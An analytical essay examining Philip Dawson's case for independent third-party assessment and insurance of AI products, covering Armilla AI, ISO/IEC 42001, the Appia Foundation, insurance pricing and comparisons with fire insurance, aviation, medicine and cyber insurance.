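# Philip Dawson's case for third-party AI assurance and independent auditing

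## Who is Philip Dawson, and why does he want outsiders to assess AI systems?

AI assurance means measuring an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and communicating the result so that other people can judge whether to trust it. Companies that build AI do some of this work themselves. In third-party assurance, a body independent of both the supplier and the user does it. Philip Dawson, a Canadian lawyer and policy adviser, has argued for third-party assurance for several years. He mainly recommends that companies get an independent technical assessment of an AI product before they buy it. He works at Armilla AI, a Toronto company that began by testing AI systems and now insures them. His argument is spread across panel answers, talks and articles on the company's site.

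Dawson has degrees from the London School of Economics and McGill and has worked for a United Nations agency and in government, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Philip Dawson*. He led public policy at Element AI, a Montreal AI company. During those years he also co-chaired the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative and held a fellowship at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Philip Dawson*. He spent years as head of AI policy at Armilla, a job that included sales work. In the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), he said he led both the company's work with governments and standards bodies and its client development with AI companies, banks, insurers and telecoms firms. Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an event transcript, gives his title as head of AI policy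 and distribution partnerships. By May of that year his colleague Griffin Wahl, in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), called him simply head of distribution. In insurance, distribution means getting policies to customers, which Armilla does through licensed brokers.

### From testing software to insurance

Armilla AI's *About Armilla* begins the company's history in 2020. Dawson began it in 2021, with an online platform for evaluating AI, according to the summary of his remarks to a techUK panel in Buckley's *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (2026). techUK is the British technology trade body. The early software served companies that wanted to test their own models for bias and weak spots during development.

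Armilla AI (2023) moved into outside assessment in August 2023, when it announced assessments of vendors' AI products and a service to help large companies check the AI they buy. In the same week it entered Lloyd's Lab, the London insurance market's start-up programme, where it designed a product warranty and a liability policy (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). Under the warranty, Armilla assessed a vendor's product and then guaranteed its performance, backed by reinsurers such as Swiss Re. The liability policy followed in April 2025. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom* that it covers legal costs and other losses businesses incur when AI systems make mistakes. In January 2026 Armilla raised the maximum cover to $25 million per customer. Armilla says it has completed more than 500 evaluations.

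Dawson recommends something his employer, Armilla, sells. Armilla charges for assessments and also sells insurance, which it prices partly on the evidence from assessments. If every large company followed his advice, Armilla would gain customers for both products, and finding customers is now Dawson's job. His argument may still be right, but when he describes what most companies fail to do, he has a commercial reason to see gaps as well as a close view of the market.

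### The terms, and a bank

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers questions about fees, cards and loans. The software company that sells it is the supplier, or vendor. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

The vendor will normally have tested the assistant before selling it. It knows the product best and has the most to gain from a good result. The bank makes its own checks, perhaps sending the vendor a questionnaire, reading its security documents and trying the product. Companies run such checks on many of the products and services they buy and call the process third-party risk management, where the "third party" is the vendor. In "third-party assessment", the third party is instead an assessor independent of both the vendor and the bank. A good assessor can run tests the bank lacks the skill to run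 and has no stake in the sale, though someone still has to pay its fee.

Several related terms have narrower meanings. An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding, so an expert review is not an audit if nobody wrote down what would count as a fail. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that it meets them. Accreditation is recognition that the certifying or testing body is itself competent and impartial.

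Dawson's argument depends heavily on the difference between certifying how a company works and testing what its product does. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers how an organisation runs its processes. According to the think tank CEPA, a company following it has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. ISO does not certify companies itself. Private bodies do the audits, and accreditors vouch for those bodies. The UK Accreditation Service, for example, accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026.

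A vendor can hold that certificate and still sell the bank an assistant that misquotes overdraft fees. The certificate is evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for noticing such errors. To find out how often they happen, someone has to ask the assistant questions and check its answers. A system-level standard would specify what kind of questions to ask, how many, and what score is good enough. According to Buckley's summary, Dawson told the techUK panel that standards for organisations exist, while methods for evaluating systems remain scattered across competing initiatives.

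At the Brookings event, Dawson called the management standard a starting point. He said Armilla asks insurance applicants whether they follow it, and he put the number of certified companies at a little over 200. He would like more system-level standards and pointed to work already under way at ISO, but he thought requirements specific to a sector or a use were not really close.

In *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape*, written for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Shankar and Dawson (2024) wrote that certification could verify claims about specific uses of AI, such as automated hiring tools, consumer lending and skin-disease screening by smartphone. They wanted such programmes to support legislation and warned against treating them as a substitute for it.

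### The argument for assessing before buying

Dawson gave the early version of his case as a member of MIT Sloan Management Review's expert panel on responsible AI. Panellists mark how far they agree with a statement and explain why. The magazine doesn't date his answers, but all of them were online by December 2024.

Dawson starts from the claim that buyers of AI systems take on risks they have not measured. He wrote that most enterprises had yet to adapt their third-party risk management to AI and did not put AI vendors or their products through risk assessments, which left them "largely blind to the risks they are taking on". The risks he named for generative AI were amplified bias, misogynistic language, vulnerability to attack and poor performance, any of which could cause legal and reputational damage.

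Dawson marked "agree" when asked whether responsible-AI programmes deal effectively with the risks of third-party tools, but he explained that they often help only once the tool is in place. His complaint is largely that many companies run no assessment tailored to the product at the point of purchase, when a buyer such as a bank can still walk away or negotiate terms. He bases this on "what I have seen" and gives no survey or count, so his phrase "most enterprises" is best read as a practitioner's impression.

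Dawson says buyers often lack the technical expertise or resources to measure AI systems themselves. A conventional program has a limited set of inputs to check, but people can type anything into a bank's chatbot, and the right answer depends on the bank's products, its customers and the law where it operates. He wrote that judging reliability across that range takes new tools and methods. His explanation is plausible for a mid-sized retailer, but less clearly so for a large bank that already employs people to validate its credit models, and he doesn't distinguish between the two.

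Dawson argues that buyers need more evidence than a vendor's internal policies and its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. In July 2026, he wrote in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that benchmarks rarely capture how a system behaves in operational conditions, and that governance policies alone do not establish how a model performs or fails (Dawson, 2026).

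Armilla's fullest treatment of benchmarks is by Stephanie Cairns, a data scientist there, rather than by Dawson. In *Moving Beyond Generic Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Cairns (2024) reviewed about twenty tests and described what each would miss in a real product. MMLU, for example, covers dozens of academic subjects but not the products and policies that a retailer's chatbot has to get right. A standard bias test may leave out disability, and hardly any would reveal that a chatbot serves non-native English speakers worse. She also argued that a customer-service bot may do more harm if customers can talk it into a 100 per cent discount than if it explains how to make a poison, since the recipe is easy to find online. People who worry about dangerous knowledge would dispute that ranking, but it seems right as a description of a retailer's own exposure. Cairns conceded that a strong general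 score probably goes with a better model, so a bank can learn something from a benchmark, though very little about how a model will handle questions on overdraft fees.

The same point applies to a model and the product built around it. In March 2026, Dawson interviewed Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of Eticas, an auditing firm that partners with Armilla, for *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026). She compared a well-tested model to a good engine, which doesn't guarantee a safe car. She said risks return when someone retrains the model, adapts it to a new setting or uses it for something its makers never intended. Dawson's questions and closing remarks make clear that he shares her view.

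Dawson therefore concludes that third-party risk management should require independent, technical assessments of AI products. This conclusion needs a premise that he usually leaves out. If the bank lacks expertise, it needs help, but it could hire its own specialists or demand better test results from the vendor. A familiar worry about relying on the vendor is its self-interest. Armilla AI's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* makes the commercial argument that when a regulator, investor or large buyer wants proof, "an internal test report rarely settles it."

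In his 2026 writing, Dawson makes a better argument against every buyer evaluating AI systems alone, which is that evidence should be reused. If forty banks buy the same assistant, it is wasteful for each to evaluate it separately. He wants evidence produced in one part of the market to carry forward to another, so that a deployer can rely on a supplier's assessment and a regulator or insurer can read the same findings.

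The reason for distrusting benchmarks also limits how much banks can share assessments. An AI system's behaviour depends on its setting, so the more closely an assessment fits one bank's documents and customers, the less of it another bank can reuse. Dawson argues that the market needs common criteria for building and comparing different assessments, not a universal test. Such criteria would reduce duplicated work but not eliminate it, because each bank would still have to check whatever it had changed.

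The panel answers addressed companies buying AI. By February 2026, *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) focused mainly on insurers, who need to know how likely a failure is and what it would cost before they can price a policy. The demand for measurement is the same, but it now comes from Armilla's own industry.

### What an assessor does

There is no single agreed procedure, but an assessment of the bank's assistant would run roughly as follows. The parties first agree on the scope, which sets out the version of the assistant the assessor will examine, the languages and customers covered, and whether the assistant only answers questions or can also take actions such as blocking a card. They also agree on the criteria, such as the share of fee questions it must answer correctly. A narrow scope costs less and can make a weak product look good, so anyone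 reading the result later should check the scope first.

Next, the assessor needs access to documents and to the system. The documents include internal policies, a description of how the system works and what data it uses, and the results of earlier tests. A test copy of the system connected to the bank's real product information is far more useful than the language model alone.

Dawson told the Brookings audience that in Armilla's experience the obstacle at this stage was typically logistics, especially at larger companies, rather than trade secrecy. The person who wanted the evaluation often worked on a product or legal team and didn't have the policies or past test results to hand, and for a new product nobody had yet gathered them in one place. Clients also had standard questions about data storage and protection, but these "were surmountable". Dawson was describing the situation two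 to three years earlier and said it had improved as the market matured. The difficulty of gathering documents is also part of why he likes ISO/IEC 42001, since a company that has gone through certification has already had to collect them.

Dawson's account is believable, but it covers only companies that build or deploy applications. He said that Armilla had worked less on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from the large AI laboratories. The companies he described had also already come to Armilla, so his sample would leave out any firm too protective of its secrets to ask for an evaluation. His colleague Wahl, summarising work by the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists security and intellectual-property worries among five causes of weak demand for outside assurance. Those worries concern developers who would have to give assessors access to their models and weights,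 the numbers a model learns in training. The two accounts are compatible if secrecy matters more the closer an assessor gets to the underlying model.

Armilla says it then tests the system for accuracy, fairness and resilience, and uses red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. For the bank, testers might ask about overdraft fees in many phrasings, with typing errors and in the English of non-native speakers, and compare each answer with the bank's published terms. They might also check whether customers who write in dialect get worse help. Red-teamers would try to extract another customer's details or get the assistant to promise a refund.

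Finally, the assessor reports what it tested, under which conditions, and how the results compare with the criteria. If the assistant answers 1,000 representative fee questions without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent (with no failures, the usual 95 per cent upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a bank that handles 200,000 such questions a month could give about 600 wrong answers. The result also applies only to the version the assessor tested.

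Armilla's clients can also get a public badge, the Armilla Verified Seal, and the findings can inform a warranty or an insurance policy. Armilla's specialists also help clients fix weaknesses, which is useful but in slight tension with Armilla's independence.

Dawson addresses his argument to buyers, but sellers seem to commission much of the assessment work. Of the six clients Armilla quotes on its assessment page, five sell AI products, and several say the result helped them with customers or an acquirer. The co-founder of one, Accend, writes that it needed an independent audit of its AI risk-assessment tool to answer a large financial-technology company's request for proposals. This testimonial, chosen by the firm that did the audit, describes the arrangement Dawson recommends, in which the buyer requires an audit and the vendor pays for it.

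## How would independent assessment become a market?

Accend bought an audit because one large customer asked for it. Requests like that can provide enough business for a few assessors, but a market can form only if many buyers ask for roughly the same thing. Vendors could then expect to recover the fee, and assessors could afford to develop good tests.

### Who would pay

A vendor will pay for an assessment if it helps close sales. A deployer such as the bank will pay if it fears what the product might do to its customers, or if its own regulator wants evidence. An insurer has a reason to require an assessment because it pays when a system it covers goes wrong. Governments can require assessments by law or as a condition of buying a system.

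In June 2024 Dawson told the Responsible AI Institute that market incentives such as company procurement were among the biggest drivers of responsible AI, "much more than regulation". He said companies were adding independent assessments to their requirements for vendors. As an example of the commercial value, he cited the acquisition of an Armilla client that made human-resources software. The press release mentioned Armilla's assessment and warranty, which suggests that someone thought the assessment was worth advertising, but doesn't show that it raised the price or secured the deal.

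Two months earlier, Dawson had been one of nineteen contributors to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), produced by the Certification Working Group. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto had set up the group with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. The group gave governments a much larger role. It argued that standards committees can describe how a company should make decisions about AI, but that only governments have the democratic authority to decide whether the aim is safety, efficiency or profit. Without agreed objectives, it argued, a certifier doesn't know what to look for and a purchaser can't compare one certificate with another. The group cited a count of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI.

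The working group also wanted governments to help create demand. Standards writers, certifiers and companies seeking certificates all have to spend money before anyone earns any, and the group thought none of them would invest without a reasonable prospect of customers. It recommended that governments require certification for high-risk uses and favour certified systems in their own purchasing. Even informal notice of such plans from a large agency, a year or two ahead, would help. Big private buyers could also signal demand on their own.

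The two positions mostly fit together. Dawson was describing what already motivated companies, while the group was recommending what would make certification work on a large scale. Government purchasing is also a form of procurement. But the line he drew between markets and regulation is blurry. A bank may demand an assessment because its regulator expects it to control its suppliers, and a company's fear of lawsuits depends on what the law allows people to sue for.

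Private buyers also pay mainly to avoid their own losses. An employer may not much care whether a hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants, unless those applicants can do something about it. Procurement alone won't solve this problem, which is a good reason to side with the working group on who sets the objectives. Dawson's colleague Wahl called regulation the most direct way to raise demand, but added that it can't cover every use of AI and works only where agreed standards exist.

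### Common criteria and the Appia Foundation

Suppose one bank asks the chatbot's vendor for an accuracy test, a second wants a bias test by a different method and a third wants a management certificate. The vendor has to pay for all three, and none of the banks can use what the others received. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group had already warned that people were treating general guidance as audit criteria, which its writers never intended. The group wanted joint certificates that would combine an audit of the organisation with an examination of the product, since existing certification rules handle the two separately.

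Dawson's answer in July 2026 was the Appia Foundation, which Armilla had joined as a founding member. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched Appia that June. Appia's members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, along with Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens, which use AI in industry, networks or payments. Other members are Nemko, which tests and certifies products, Naaia, which sells compliance tools, and Armilla, the only member from insurance. Appia's executive director is Craig Shank, apparently the same person who chaired the working group.

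Appia plans to write specifications in two layers. The first sets out what a system or its maker must achieve, drawing on existing laws, standards and contracts. The second sets out how an assessor checks whether those requirements are met. For the bank's assistant, the first layer might require that customers get accurate information about charges. The second would then have to specify how to choose the test questions, what to compare the answers with and what score passes.

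Each company would produce evidence about only the part of the system it controls, and the next company in the chain would rely on that evidence. The language model's developer would cover the model, the chatbot's vendor would add tests of the finished assistant, and the bank would test whatever it had configured or connected. A regulator could then see how the bank's obligations had been assessed. An insurer could, as Dawson put it, tell "an unsupported assertion" from a system assessed against credible criteria. Nemko Digital (2026) calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status", so passing would not make the bank legally compliant, and the bank would remain responsible for its own use of the assistant.

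This respects the division of labour the working group wanted, because Appia takes its objectives from elsewhere. But when a law requires adequate accuracy, someone has to turn "adequate" into a number. Whoever picks 99 per cent over 95 is deciding how many customers may get a wrong answer, which seems like the kind of decision the group reserved for governments. Appia's members write the specifications, and all thirteen founding members are companies, some of which sell the systems that will be assessed. Dawson argues that neutral and open governance will make the evidence credible. The Appia Foundation has promised an advisory board with people from academia, government and civil society, and the credibility of the evidence may depend largely on whether that board can change a threshold or only comment on it.

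At the launch, Nemko Digital gave August 2026 as the target for detailed specifications, but no release was known by early December. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise describes the specifications as something Appia "will develop". The foundation has also left open whether it or others will run certification schemes. Its membership is impressive, but an assessor can't test the bank's assistant against criteria that are still in draft.

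### Insurance as the source of demand

By 2026 Dawson's argument relied more on insurers. An assessment produces evidence of how a system fails, which the insurer uses to set the price and terms of a policy. Better systems get better terms, so vendors and deployers have a financial reason to improve their systems and to have an independent assessor confirm the improvement. Dawson's historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body that fire insurers supported.

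Underwriters, he writes, start by reconstructing the specific ways a system can fail. Multiplying each failure's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

expected annual loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … 

Here p is the probability of a particular failure in a year and L is the loss it would cause.

In an invented policy for the bank's assistant, the underwriter sees a 4 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss, perhaps from wrong advice about fees, and a 1 per cent chance of a $2 million loss from a leak of customer data. Each contributes $20,000, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. If an assessment led the underwriter to cut the first probability to 2 per cent, the expected loss would fall by $10,000. A $25,000 assessment would therefore not recover its cost in one year through a lower premium alone.

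Real premiums are higher than expected losses because they also cover the insurer's costs, capital and profit. If the insurer charged $1.50 for every dollar of expected loss, the saving would be $15,000, which is still too little. The bank could spread the fee over several years, but the vendor will probably have updated the assistant by then and the assessment will be out of date.

An assessment makes more financial sense if many customers share the cost. If forty banks rely on one $25,000 assessment, it costs them $625 each, so the reuse that Appia promises is important to the insurance argument. An assessment also makes more financial sense if it helps the vendor win a contract. In this example, one extra sale could easily be worth more than the discount, which suggests that Dawson's earlier emphasis on procurement was sounder.

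An assessment could also lead the underwriter to raise the first probability from 4 to 8 per cent, which would increase the expected loss by $20,000. A vendor with doubts about its product therefore has a reason to avoid testing, unless insurers charge more for untested systems or refuse to cover them.

Armilla says it uses assessments this way. Dawson and Wahl write that it builds third-party assurance, technical evaluations and certification evidence into its underwriting, and that it considers whether a company's practices align with ISO/IEC 42001.

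Armilla also says it has declined applicants. Refusal can be a much stronger incentive than a discount, at least for a vendor whose customers insist on insurance, but it has little effect on a company that can do without a policy. Dawson and Wahl, summarising a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park, acknowledge that the largest AI developers may be able to bear their own losses. Others may assume they are already covered. Wahl says most existing policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they neither include nor exclude it, and expects demand for specialised cover to grow as insurers write explicit exclusions.

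#### Little to calibrate the prices

The worked example took the probabilities as given, but in practice they are the hardest part to estimate. An assessor can measure how often the assistant gets a fee wrong, but most wrong answers never lead to a claim, while one might start a class action. Estimating the probability of a $500,000 loss from an error rate therefore takes judgement, which an insurer would normally check against past claims.

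Insurers have few past losses to check against, and Bogen and Park found that actuaries often have to fall back on assumptions and substitute data. This could take a long time to change. If an insurer covers 100 similar assistants for a year, it should expect four of the $500,000 losses at a 4 per cent rate and two at a 2 per cent rate. But even if the true rate is 4 per cent, there is nearly a one in four chance that it will see two or fewer, so it could learn very little from a quiet year about whether the discount was justified.

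Dawson argues that litigation history can't fill the gap, because past lawsuits mostly involve older systems that were less capable and less autonomous. His company, Armilla, nevertheless says it uses litigation data. The two positions are partly compatible, because an underwriter can learn from a past case over a chatbot's false promise what kinds of claim succeed and what they cost to defend, even if the case is a poor guide to how often a newer system will make false promises. But Dawson goes further, saying that neither probability nor severity can be extrapolated from past litigation. The weaker claim that lawsuits are not enough on their own would fit Armilla's practice better.

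If old lawsuits are a poor guide because AI systems change so quickly, as Dawson argues, then old insurance claims will be a poor guide too, though he doesn't take the argument that far. By the time an insurer has enough claims to test its prices, many of those claims will involve systems that are no longer sold. That makes direct measurement more important, as he says, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the measurements predict losses.

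#### When many customers fail together

Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. That assumption is weaker for AI systems because many products run on the same few models. In his July article, Dawson notes that one AI system can underlie many applications, but he doesn't discuss how this affects insurers.

An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 4 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss in a year, expects 40 losses, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, there will be between about 28 and 52 of them in most years, costing roughly $14 million to $26 million. An insurer with $50 million set aside is quite safe.

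Suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same model and the loss comes from a fault in it. There are no claims in 96 years out of 100, but in each of the other four every company claims and the insurer owes $500 million. The average is still $20 million a year, so the expected-loss formula gives the same result in both cases, but the second would ruin the insurer. Real portfolios fall somewhere between these two cases, and it's hard to know where.

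Some insurers cap the cover for each customer, as Armilla does at $25 million, but this only limits the loss from one very large claim, not from a thousand ordinary ones. Insurers can also limit how many customers they cover who use the same model, exclude failures that begin with the model's developer, or pass some of the risk to reinsurers. These measures make cover scarcer, narrower or more expensive, so insurance creates less demand for testing.

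Sharing evidence adds to the problem, because if every insurer relies on the same assessment of a popular model and the assessor missed a fault, they will all misprice their policies at once. Appia exists to reduce duplicate testing, but some duplication would be worth keeping for the most widely used models.

### Is there demand yet?

Even people who want this market to succeed say demand is low. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that demand does not reflect the value of independent assurance. Dawson took part in a 2025 workshop that informed the non-profit's work, so the findings are not entirely independent of his circle, but they are less favourable to insurance than his articles are.

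Besides worries about secrecy, Wahl lists four other barriers from that work: limited awareness of AI risks, limited awareness that outside assurance exists, fragmented regulation and developers' reliance on in-house experts. Shared criteria might help a company that is waiting to see which rules will apply, but they would do little for one that doesn't know it has a problem.

The Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase the use of independent assurance eventually, but says that for now "insurance is not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake", because insurers first need better assurance. Dawson wants insurers to create demand for assessments, but they can't price AI well until there are more and better assessments, so demand has to come from somewhere else first. The organisation also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, which leaves out harms that nobody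 can sue over.

People in the field seem to favour government action. At a workshop in Glasgow, the organisers asked which measures would do most to raise demand for assurance. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41 per cent chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. Fewer chose promoting insurance, and Pratt suggests that people may understand it less well or expect less from it. The poll was small and the respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on assurance, so it is a weak guide to what customers would respond to. Assurers there also said that clients requested monitoring after deployment less than any other service, but an insurer would want it badly because a policy stays in force while the system changes.

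The British government's figures look more encouraging, but they cover more than independent assessment. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology department, DSIT, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance. They generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of what they produce minus what they buy in. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and those accounted for £0.36 billion. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The total also includes advice, training and software tools. The market for the independent assessments Dawson recommends must therefore be a good deal smaller than a billion pounds.

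The number of specialists had risen from 17 in a 2023 study, which suggests growth. The forecasts are not much evidence of existing demand, because they vary so much with their assumptions. DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the potential at more than £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much, if the country removes barriers to AI adoption.

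DSIT's research on customers gives Dawson's 2024 claim some support. Most users of assurance were trying to protect their reputations, which is a market incentive. Demand was strongest in sectors such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where such checks are already routine. But those sectors are heavily regulated, and foreign rules were also creating demand in Britain. DSIT cited signs that British customers seeking assurance were increasingly looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. Many potential buyers don't yet know what to ask for. Of the business leaders surveyed, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments, but only 61 per cent with conformity assessments and 35 per cent with red-teaming.

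The government's roadmap focuses on the quality of assessors. Ministers judged it too early to accredit assurance firms or certify their methods because standards are still developing. They chose to build a profession first, with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and promised an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques. Apparently to carry out this plan, the government launched a consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Better-trained assessors would make Dawson's advice easier to follow. But the roadmap does not cover certification of AI products, so British buyers will have to look elsewhere for the system-level criteria he considers most urgent.

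## Do the comparisons with other audited industries hold?

Dawson compares AI to industries where outsiders already test products and insurers rely on the results. His main precedent is fire insurance. People he has interviewed or spoken alongside have added medicine, aviation and cyber insurance. Buyers and insurers created the demand for testing in some of these industries, but governments created it in others, so not all the comparisons support his reliance on the market.

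### Fire insurers and their laboratories

In his July 2026 article, Dawson gives two examples. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) opened in 1894 with support from fire insurers and gave buyers a practical sign that an electrical product met recognised safety requirements. FM Global, a property insurer, built engineering and loss prevention into its insurance.

FM Global is the older example. Its history begins in 1835, when Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had installed fire doors and sprinklers. According to the Hagley Library, an American archive, the insurer refused, and rates were rising for all mill owners whatever their record. Allen and other owners of well-protected mills then set up a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders.

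The mutual inspected its members' mills regularly. The inspectors' findings on the causes of fires eventually led to a testing laboratory in 1886, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, an account of his approach to loss prevention. The Hagley Library notes that the company also ran an accreditation system for fire-suppression equipment. Inspectors found out what burned, which helped the laboratory test devices that might stop it, and owners who installed good ones had fewer fires to pay for. By 1900 the factory mutuals insured about $1 billion of risks. Atkinson (1900), who ran one of them, called preventing loss the "prime motive" of the system and treated paying for fires as incidental.

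Dawson is right about UL's origins. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says that William Merrill, who had worked on electrical safety at the Chicago world's fair, started UL above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, names his backers as the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank with no stake in the company, describes UL as one of several laboratories and institutes that American insurers founded or funded to understand risks and improve standards.

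He leaves out how much the insurers had to cooperate. If one insurer had paid for a laboratory alone, its competitors could have used the labels for free. Merrill's backers were associations rather than single companies. *Shaped by Risk*, Baranoff's history of American fire insurance from 1790 to 1920, describes how great fires repeatedly bankrupted insurers. The survivors spread their business geographically and formed a "cooperative regime", and they eventually had to adapt to state regulation of their rates. AI insurers have cooperated much less so far. The Appia Foundation is the obvious place for them to share the cost of criteria, but Armilla was the only insurer among its founding members.

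Dawson acknowledges that AI is "more dynamic, contextual, and probabilistic" than electrical equipment or industrial property, because a system can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to the next. He still thinks "the underlying market logic holds": standards set expectations, independent assessment produces evidence, and evidence makes a risk easier to insure.

That seems right as a general claim, but the fire insurers' test results stayed valid for longer than an AI insurer's would. If a lamp socket passes a test in March, sockets of the same design will behave the same way in November, so the maker can spread the cost of the test over years of sales. The bank's chatbot may change several times in those months. FM Global is therefore a better precedent than UL, because FM Global's inspectors kept returning to the same mill to see how its owner was running it. An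 AI insurer that followed their example would have to test the chatbot inside the bank and again after each important change, which is much more work than checking for a label.

The losses also fall on different people. A mill fire destroyed the owner's own property, so the owner and the insurer both wanted fewer fires. AI liability insurance largely concerns harm to other people, and if a bank's AI system makes an error but nobody sues, the bank and its insurer lose nothing.

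### Accounts, medicines and aircraft

When Dawson interviewed Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas in March 2026, he said that auditing a live, continuously evolving AI system is very different from auditing financial statements. Last year's accounts don't change while the auditor examines them. Galdon-Clavell agreed that the work was different but said, "I don't think it's difficult!" In her view, people trained in quantitative social science know how to measure a complicated social setting.

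Another difference is that financial auditors apply accounting standards that other people wrote. Galdon-Clavell said that for language models in education, Eticas has suggested to clients that unidentified harm or drift should stay below 2 per cent. The figure may be sensible, but the auditor is proposing the pass mark as well as checking the result. If the limit applies to conversations, a school system with 10,000 a month could pass with almost 200 unnoticed problems each month.

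The two kinds of audit have more in common commercially, since the client usually hires and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, cites accountancy as evidence that independent professionals can review highly sensitive information. It also uses Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. The proposal describes an "expectations gap" in which the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, though the auditor's job is more modest. A customer who saw an assessor's badge on the bank's chatbot could easily mistake it for a guarantee too.

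Galdon-Clavell made the comparisons with medicine and aviation. She said that vaccines must go through clinical trials and then surveillance once on the market, and that many fields, including aviation, require incident reporting. With AI, people often have "zero visibility" of the risks that appear after release. She likened this to designing planes without ever getting data on whether they fly.

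Both examples are good arguments for checking systems in use, but weaker evidence that customers will demand the checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that pre-market approval of medicines became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. The thalidomide tragedy then led governments to require evidence of efficacy too. Patients couldn't have judged these drugs for themselves, and people who deal with a bank's chatbot are in much the same position.

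Aviation is a more mixed case. Industry leaders thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules, so they championed the 1926 US law that made some certification compulsory. Appia's members may be making a similar calculation, though they are writing specifications rather than asking for a law. Aviation also supports Dawson's preference for outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

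Incident reporting could be especially useful for AI because many firms may use the same system, which also makes AI hard to insure. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a report from one can warn the others. Similarly, if forty banks use the same chatbot, one bank's report of a serious error could help the other thirty-nine. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argued for an AI incident reporting system on the techUK panel with Dawson in February 2026. According to Buckley, Szpruch wanted reports to cover how developers had tested a system and what controls were in place, so that others could improve their own tests. But airlines report incidents because they have to, whereas a bank that expects a lawsuit has a good reason to keep quiet. The same reluctance to report was one of the problems in cyber insurance.

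### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of Dawson's idea, because it also covers fast-changing software and its supporters made similar promises. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the market (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). Officials and companies hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked and then charge less to customers who used them.

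Szpruch told the panel that insurers instead fell back on superficial surveys because they found it hard to assess a company's security properly. Szpruch added that customers often chose the insurers that scrutinized them least. After a breach, the threat of lawsuits made companies reluctant to share what they knew, and insurers often sent lawyers before technical staff. Even 15 to 20 years of incident data had limited value for prediction, Szpruch said, because the threats changed so quickly.

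The invented policy for the bank's chatbot shows how a careful insurer can lose business. Suppose the insurer requires the $25,000 assessment and, after a good result, charges a $45,000 premium, so the bank pays $70,000 in all. A rival that sends only a questionnaire charges $60,000, so the bank saves $10,000 by going there, even though its chatbot would have passed the assessment. If forty banks share the assessment and split its cost equally, the bank's total with the careful insurer drops to $45,625, and that insurer wins the customer. The rival would then be left with the weaker systems and would probably have to raise its price. Shared evidence could prevent some of what went wrong in cyber insurance, but only if the assessments are good enough to distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones.

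Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurance to fail as cyber insurance did. They write that most cyber insurers simply base prices on a company's revenue and industry, so customers learn that better security won't lower their premiums. A questionnaire can establish that a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but miss the old accounts where nobody turned it on. A surge of ransomware claims surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems are, if anything, harder to assess, and that only regulation before harm occurs is likely to change much. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now.

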